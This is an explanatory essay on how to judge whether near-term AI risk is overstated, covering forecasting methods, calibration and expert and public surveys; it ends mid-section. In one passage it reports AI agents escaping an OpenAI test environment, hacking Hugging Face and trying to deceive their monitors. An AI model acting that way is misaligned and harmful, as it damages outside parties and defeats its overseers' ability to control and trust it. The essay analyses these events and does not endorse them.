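# Is Near-Term AI Risk Overstated or Understated? Judging Experts by Credentials and Track Records

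## What it means to overstate or understate a risk

Near-term AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause within about five years of the statement being judged. Much of the public argument about it concerns whether people exaggerate it or play it down. Few readers can check for themselves, because private companies own the strongest models, testing them properly takes skills and computing power that most people lack, and many of the disputed events have not happened. Most people therefore judge a claim about the risk by how much they trust the person making it.

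That is hard because well-placed people disagree. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for research on the neural networks behind today's AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he is the only one of the three not deeply concerned about the technology's risks. Industry is split too. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. He sees a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10% over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill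 us by decade-end'* (2026).

### Four ways to misstate a risk

In ordinary speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "risk" refers rather vaguely to a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Risk analysts use tighter definitions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet consists of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequences *x*:

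R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

A likelihood also needs a time period. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers generally state it per unit of time, such as a year, and Paté-Cornell (2025) refers to the probability of failure in a given time frame. A speaker can therefore misstate a risk's probability, severity, timing or kind. Overstating a risk means presenting it as more likely, more severe or sooner than the evidence at the time supported, and understating it means the reverse. A mistake about the kind of risk is neither an overstatement nor an understatement, but it leads people to guard against the wrong thing.

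Disputes about probability are the most familiar. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that media hype about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, is "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening".

Severity is easier to blur. In the same article, ABC News described a scenario in which AI escapes human control and kills "millions of people or even all of humanity". Those two outcomes differ by a factor of about a thousand. Someone who has good evidence for the smaller disaster but talks about the larger one overstates the severity, even if they get the probability right. Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an event by a measure of how bad it would be, a convention that *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* calls standard in the profession. By this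 measure, a 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, though they call for very different evidence and precautions.

Listeners tend to forget the time frame of a risk estimate. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and he called the risk from current models "low". If the danger were spread evenly, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year and about 5% over five years. His remark about current models suggests less than that early on and more later. Huang was talking about 2030. The two men plainly disagree, but both of their numbers could be right if all the danger lay after 2030. A listener who takes Hubinger's 10% to mean the risk by 2030 overstates his claim.

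Kind is the least obvious of the four, and an event from the summer of 2026 illustrates it. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a sealed test environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them and that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that the incident exposed how hard it is to make AI take account of its overseers' goals, since the agents tried to deceive their human monitors. LeCun's view implies that better test environments would solve the problem, while Jackson's implies that the main problem would remain. Both accept that the hack took place, so counting hacks will not show which of them is right about the kind of risk.

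There is also no settled way to measure the other dimensions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on more than 100 experts to survey the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they called it essential to understand the "mechanisms, severity, and likelihood" of AI risks. But according to the trade paper Computer Weekly, they also found that researchers know too little about how to assess a new risk's severity, spread or likely timing. That should lower confidence in precise claims from either camp.

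### Capability forecasts and harm forecasts

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, while a harm forecast predicts the damage they will cause. That damage also depends on who uses the systems, how well others defend themselves and how widely the technology spreads.

Someone in January 2026 could have predicted that by mid-September AI agents would break out of a test environment and hack another company without human direction, and that a swarm of such agents would shut down hospitals. The first prediction, about capability, came true with the attack on Hugging Face. The second, about harm, had not come true when Jackson spoke to ABC News in mid-September and described an attack on hospitals as something that might happen "in the next instance".

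The circumstances of the hack help to explain why it demonstrated a dangerous capability without causing a catastrophe. OpenAI had removed safeguards to test the limits of its models, and the agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete the test. A catastrophe would have required a different target whose defences also failed. The absence of one is therefore only weak evidence that the models lack the capability, and sceptics are wrong to treat it as proof that the models are weak. People who warn of the risk make the opposite mistake when they present a demonstrated capability as if the damage had already happened.

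### Why one outcome rarely proves a probability wrong

Before the 2016 US presidential election, most analysts gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 95% chance of winning. She lost, and many people concluded that the forecasters had been wrong. In *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, calls this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a single occurrence does not refute the forecast. Gardner concedes that the lower the forecast probability, the more reason there is to suspect it was wrong. He also recounts how Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, "almost had to pound the table" to make policy-makers see that an 80% chance of something left a 20% chance that it would not happen.

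A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Huang's forecast of 0% could be proved wrong this way. Hubinger gave extinction a 10% chance, so if humanity is alive and well in ten years, the outcome he thought nine times likelier will have happened. If humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecast.

Many statements about AI are too vague to assess. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock observed that high-status pundits have mastered "the art of appearing to go out on a limb". They describe a vivid scenario without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can judge their accuracy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was this vague when he acknowledged in September 2026 that AI could go "very badly". LeCun's view that many of the risks are overblown is also too vague, unless he adds which ones,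 by how much and by when.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Because a single outcome shows so little, evaluators usually collect many forecasts by the same person and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen.

In an early example, the meteorologist Glenn Brier compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). When the stated chance of rain was between 80% and 100%, it rained half the time. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more frequent at higher stated chances, but they overstated the chance of rain at the upper end. A single wet or dry day could not have revealed this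 problem. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

Calibration alone is not enough. If it rains on three days in ten, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding which day to carry an umbrella. Brier proposed a score that takes account of both qualities. In the form now usual, the Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all *N* forecasts:

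B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. The last column below gives the average score each forecast would get over many events whose true chance was 10%.

| Stated probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens | Average score if the true chance is 10% |
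|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% gets the lowest average Brier score, and lower is better. The same holds for any true chance, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting a higher or lower number than they believe. Brier wrote that anyone who forecasts only 0% or 100% without the skill to justify it is "fooling nobody but himself".

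The table shows that scores are less useful for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 0% does only slightly worse on average than one who says 10%, scoring 0.10 against 0.09, and he does slightly better whenever nothing happens. It takes a long run of forecasts to reveal his error. Nobody has a long run of forecasts about human extinction, so we have to rely on forecasters' scores on other questions, and how well those scores carry over is debatable.

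### The likelihood ratio

Evidence can shift an opinion without settling the matter. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing its probability if one hypothesis is true by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds of the first hypothesis over its rival before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose a reader thinks an AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, which is odds of 1 to 1. An engineer who worked on the system then warns about it. If engineers in that position would warn 60% of the time when a system is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3. The odds that the system is dangerous become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the engineer had been just as likely to warn either way, the ratio would have been 1, and the warning, however alarming, should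 not have changed the reader's estimate. These percentages are invented, and in real cases people argue mostly about what they should be.

The same arithmetic applies when nothing happens. Suppose we start with even odds between two hypotheses, that the chance of some disaster is 10% and that it is zero, and the period passes without a disaster. That outcome was certain if the risk was zero and 90% likely if it was 10%, so the ratio in favour of zero risk is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and its probability rises from 50% to about 53%. Ten separate periods of the same kind without a disaster would raise it to about 74%. The absence of a disaster therefore supports the sceptic, but much less than "it didn't happen" suggests in conversation.

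### Terms for judging a speaker

A credential is a formal sign of competence, such as a degree, a post, publications or an employer. The Turing Award is a strong credential, but LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all hold it, so it doesn't help decide which of them to believe about risk. A track record is all of a person's earlier predictions, including the wrong ones, together with their outcomes.

Deference means adopting another person's view because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. Patients do it with doctors every day, often sensibly.

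A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people we hear from are not typical of those who could have spoken. An engineer who resigns in alarm may make the news, while a colleague who sees no danger and stays in her job does not. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favors a comfortable or useful conclusion, usually without noticing. It differs from lying because a person can do it and be entirely sincere. Huang alleges that the executives who warn of catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", which accuses them of hiding their motives. Huang could be engaging in motivated reasoning too, as Hong notes that Nvidia's market value has jumped with demand for AI.

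### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Two people can agree on every estimate of a risk and still disagree about what to do. Gardner gives the example of Russian roulette, where the odds favour survival but should reassure nobody, because the chance of dying is one in six. Kaplan and Garrick observed that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks, so the decision also depends on the drawbacks of the alternatives and the possible benefits of taking the risk.

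How we judge a risk also depends on who bears it. Hansson (2013), a philosopher, asks whether people's consent justifies exposing them to a risk, and what would make the distribution of that risk fair. He adds that many risk assessments contain moral values that assessors ought to identify and state. In arguments about AI, calling a risk "overstated" often involves moral values that go unstated. When LeCun calls talk of AI killing everyone "incredibly destructive", he is objecting to the warnings' effects on the public and the industry. He may be right about those effects, but they don't change how probable the disaster is. People who warn of disaster can make the same mistake by treating an outcome as likely because it would be terrible.

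For a reader who cannot test the models, the remaining steps begin with looking at what the public and the experts believe, then checking earlier forecasts of AI risk against what happened. The next steps are to decide who counts as an expert on the question asked, weigh that person's track record, and allow for selection and motive. The reader can practise on one much-cited episode, a Google engineer's 2022 claim that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, before applying all the steps to a warning from September 2026.

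## Finding out what the public and the experts believe

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five recent surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways. In each one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The wording still affected the percentages. When the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

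An October poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and they are optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. Democrats were more likely to call AI's risks very serious (53%) than independents (45%) or Republicans (29%) in a September poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that concern was rising among young adults, who fear for their jobs. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

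*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably choose "concerned", which specifies neither a probability nor a date, so the figure doesn't show how many Americans expect extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

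### Experts are more hopeful

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* directly compares the two groups, using 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. In both groups, 38% were equally excited and concerned.

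About 76% of the experts also thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. This part of the gap doesn't have to come from a disagreement about AI, because an AI researcher whose skills are in demand and a clerk whose job is at risk may both be right about their own prospects.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, studied how people weigh AI's benefits against its risks. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, among them AI that creates many jobs and AI that considers humans a threat. Each person used six-point scales to rate a random 15 of these on how likely they were within ten years, how risky and how useful they would be, and whether they would be positive or negative overall. The experts considered the developments more likely, less risky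 and more useful than the public did.

The two groups also combined their ratings differently. In reaching an overall verdict, the public gave risk half the weight of benefit and the experts gave it a third. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this does. Suppose everyone agrees that a development has a benefit of 2 and a risk of 5 on a common scale:

- Public: 2 − (1/2 × 5) = −0.5
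- Experts: 2 − (1/3 × 5) ≈ +0.3

The public would reject the development and the experts would welcome it, even though they agree on everything it would do. Even the public gave benefit more weight than risk, which contradicts the common picture of a public ruled by fear. The results for single developments are less reliable than the overall pattern because the 119 experts gave 15 ratings each, or only about 25 per development.

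### Slower progress and less hope

Pew and Brauner's team finished their surveys before the AI agents of 2026 existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more recent and surveys the same groups repeatedly. Besides AI experts and members of the public, it includes superforecasters, who are generalists chosen because their past predictions, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions, were unusually accurate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

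| Wave 8 question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
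| AI will make people better at difficult decisions | 58.3% | – | 36.9% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The first two rows use a measure devised by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs to do it, then finds the longest tasks a model completes at a given success rate. An eight-hour task is about a day's work for a skilled programmer. The dates show what people expected in spring 2026. When the survey opened, the best result at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already within the range the groups had forecast for the end of the year.

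In Wave 8, respondents also forecast AI's importance in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture and Level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The superforecasters' figures were nearly the same, and the public's were lower.

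The institute had asked this question nine months earlier, so it could see who had changed their minds. Among people who answered both times, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

The last main question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039. The superforecasters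 also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The public expected AI to improve more slowly than the experts did, and was less hopeful about the result. The two views are compatible because the first is a forecast of capability and the second is a judgement about effects. Someone can believe that AI won't reliably do a day's programming until 2037 and that it is already putting people out of work, spreading falsehoods and weakening friendships, since none of those harms requires that ability.

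Expecting slow AI progress can be a reason to expect fewer benefits, since many of the promised benefits depend on very capable systems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, from June and July 2026. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected rapid progress to save lives, but expected a smaller difference between slow and rapid progress. People who expect modest AI, and expect less from advanced AI, have fewer benefits to weigh against its downsides.

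The public gives more weight to risk, which would lower its hopes further. Distrust of the industry explains less of the difference than one might think, because experts are almost as distrustful. When Pew asked in 2024, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly.

Group figures cannot show whether the people who chose dates after 2037 are the same people who expect AI to do harm. Also, 42.0% expect a positive effect, but the other 58% do not all expect a negative one, because some expect no great effect either way.

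### Who expects a disaster

The public is less hopeful about AI than the experts, but in Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it thought a disaster was less likely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

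This fits the rest of the public's answers. People who think AI will stay fairly limited for longer should expect fewer major benefits and fewer major accidents. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and both become more plausible as AI systems grow more capable and widespread.

Most of that risk falls after the five-year near term. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough near-term probability of about 16% for experts (0.62 × 0.25) and about 18% for superforecasters.

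The estimates were far lower for a much larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100 those figures rise to 2% and 10%.

Another group of experts gave more alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments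 carry on as they are. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power.

"Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. A costly wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone. LEAP's larger catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, so the two studies' figures for "catastrophe" describe very different events.

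But definitions do not explain the whole gap. LEAP's smaller event has the same financial threshold as the Delphi study and a far lower threshold for deaths. LEAP's experts put the chance of that event by 2031 at about 16% from all AI causes together, while the Delphi panel gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The difference may be partly because the Delphi study counted intangible harms and reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. The panels also consisted of different people.

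Saeri and colleagues warn that the 10% line is a convenient reference point, and that a small change in the definitions could push some risks across it. They also warn against adding up the 18 probabilities to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could count under several headings and one disaster could make others more likely.

The experts' forecasts of harm also depended on what people do about the risks. When the researchers asked the experts to assume practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and that for reckless competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Quoting the higher numbers without the assumption behind them overstates what the experts believe.

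### Ranking worries and estimating probabilities

The much-quoted figure that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first seems to contradict all this. It comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, and 3.4% fell under existential risk. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024.

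The researchers were naming a worry, not estimating a probability. Someone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction could still name disinformation as the greater worry because it is already happening. The question also allowed only one worry, and answers varied widely. The largest category was malicious use, at just 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%.

The totals also depend on how the answers are grouped. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, separately from existential risk, and 4.0% of answers mentioned it. Adding these two categories to those for loss of human agency, unspecified safety fears and advanced AI gives a total of at most 12.0%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That would rival the figure for malicious use. But merging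 categories raises the totals for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, most researchers in 2024 were chiefly worried about what people do with AI.

In the Delphi study, the same experts answered both kinds of question. They estimated probabilities and each chose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among their concerns with only 26.8%, while dangerous capabilities, which they had given the highest chance of catastrophe, got 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth by severity. The rankings differ partly because the experts estimated probabilities only for risks they knew well but chose their concerns from the full list.

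Earlier surveys relied on probability estimates. The best known, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% among 1,321 answers to one version of the question. The average was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The objection has some force, but answers to an open question don't show how likely people think their second and third worries are. The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most of the systems people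 now argue about.

### Who ends up in the sample

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put almost the same question to a very different group, the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard University. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, which argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate was between 40% and 60% beforehand. After the talk and a discussion that included counterarguments, it was between 60% and 80%.

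The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, which probably explains much of the gap between their answers and the researchers' 5%. The wording also differed, because the Harvard question told people to assume that companies develop AI largely without outside interference. The hour-long event then moved the answers further, mainly among newcomers to the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a trend.

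Surveys of experts have the same problem in subtler forms. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those they invited. Saeri and colleagues recruited through invitations, recommendations and professional networks, and also accepted volunteers. They required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Those rules favour people who work on AI's dangers, and the researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so each estimate is based on fewer people than the headline figure of 272.

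Saeri and colleagues add that their panel consisted of risk specialists without a forecasting record, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as a 2022 forecasting tournament found. But in LEAP, superforecasters gave the higher figure for the smaller AI disaster.

A survey's results can depend on which experts are in the sample. In Pew's survey, 53% of the male experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 30% of the women. At those rates, about 49% of a panel that is 81% male, like O'Donovan's, would be more excited than concerned, compared with about 42% of a panel split evenly between men and women. Answers to another question differed by employer, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

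### The disputed LEAP question

LEAP's critics have focused on a question from its first wave, in the summer of 2025. The institute described three possible worlds for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It later reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out that the institute had instead asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030.

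A calculation by titotal shows why a forecast of the panel's opinion differs from a forecast of AI progress. A hypothetical forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then (0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.2), or about 36%, well above the 23% she gives to rapid progress.

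A forecast of the share of votes doesn't show how certain the forecaster is. Someone who is certain that half the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 50%, and so should someone who thinks it equally likely that everyone or nobody will. It also seems that not all the panellists understood the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread it.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post announcing the panel, carries the same correction. The institute defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also argued that the mistake had little effect on its main findings. titotal accepts that scoring is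 useful but would also have asked directly for the probability of each scenario. That seems right, since most readers want that number.

The error does not affect the forecasts of eight-hour tasks or AI disasters, because those questions were about events. Wave 8's AGI question has a milder form of the problem. Its 80% is the chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists, so it reflects beliefs about the panel as well as about AI.

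Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the "slow" world was too advanced. It included robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. If the least ambitious option already assumes a lot of progress, it may lead people to expect more than they otherwise would.

### How much risk people will accept

Some surveys measure how much risk people would accept rather than how large they think it is. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) described a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist who also worked on the Delphi study, compared this expectation with forecasters' estimates and concluded that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying.

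The comparison starts from about 150 deaths a year in commercial aviation. Four thousand times that is 600,000 deaths a year, which Noetel likens to five Dreamliner jets crashing every day. The 600,000 is a yearly average based on a small chance of an enormous loss, since the forecasters he cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. AI is not killing people at that rate now, so the image of daily crashes makes a possible future disaster sound like a present one.

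Other questions in the survey reveal more about people's tolerance for risk because they state the probability. About 80% of the Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A person who thinks the true risk is far below 5% could still say yes. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. A better forecast would not settle that disagreement, because the question fixed both the risk and the reward.

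Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, wants AI-specific regulation to be a last resort, because badly designed rules could slow innovation. It could accept Noetel's 2% estimate and still disagree with him about what to give up to reduce the risk. His survey figures don't show what the public would give up either, because respondents could ask for aviation-level safety without giving up anything. They might choose differently if the delay meant losing a tool they use every day.

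### Which group worries about what

The public's greater concern is not spread evenly over every subject. When Pew asked about particular dangers in 2024, these shares were extremely or very concerned:

| Danger | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in AI | 55% | 55% |

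The two groups disagree most about jobs. Their difference over human connection is harder to interpret, because in LEAP's 2026 survey almost equal shares of experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships. The surveys used different samples and wording, but experts may expect about the same harm as the public and worry less about it, perhaps because they expect more benefits from AI.

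O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared AI researchers with the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. But 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers.

The public is more worried than experts about jobs, human connection and its own prospects, and expects less good from AI overall. The two groups are about equally worried about false information and bias. But experts think a deadly or very costly AI disaster is more likely than the public does. So whether experts are more worried than the public depends on whether the question is about everyday life or disasters and, for disasters, on which experts are asked.

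## Checking earlier forecasts of AI risk against what happened

The beliefs of experts and the public deserve more weight if people who held similar beliefs in the past turned out to be right. This is hard to check because anyone can support either side by picking true examples. A writer who thinks AI warnings are hysterical can cite a text generator from 2019 that did little harm, though its makers had hesitated to publish it, while one who thinks experts are complacent can cite a virology test on which AI matched top specialists about five years sooner than most forecasters expected.

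Single cases can show how forecasts go wrong, but not how often, so it is safer to start with complete sets of numerical forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcomes, and to count every forecast in each set. Such sets are rare, and their results still depend on which questions the question writers chose to ask.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and the social network X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four in five of those had five years or less.

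They were also worried. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If worried people habitually exaggerate what AI can do, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
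|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended AI research problems (1 = a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software faults to fix | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% chance of "medium" | Yes |
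| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% chance of "high" | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk rating | Medium | 40% chance of "high" | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| OpenAI raises its rating for AI acting autonomously | Low | 65% chance of "medium" | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
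| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first five rows are benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Four of the five results came in above the median forecast, two of them only just, and the fifth, on fixing software, came in below it. The forecasters underestimated hacking ability by 20 percentage points. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI suspects that they did not extend the existing trend and that they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which might attract scrutiny.

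The mathematics forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterward was about 10% above it. Pooling the two groups largely cancelled their errors.

#### Scoring two of the risk forecasts

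The risk ratings came from OpenAI's own safety framework, which graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The median forecasts for two of them earned these Brier scores:
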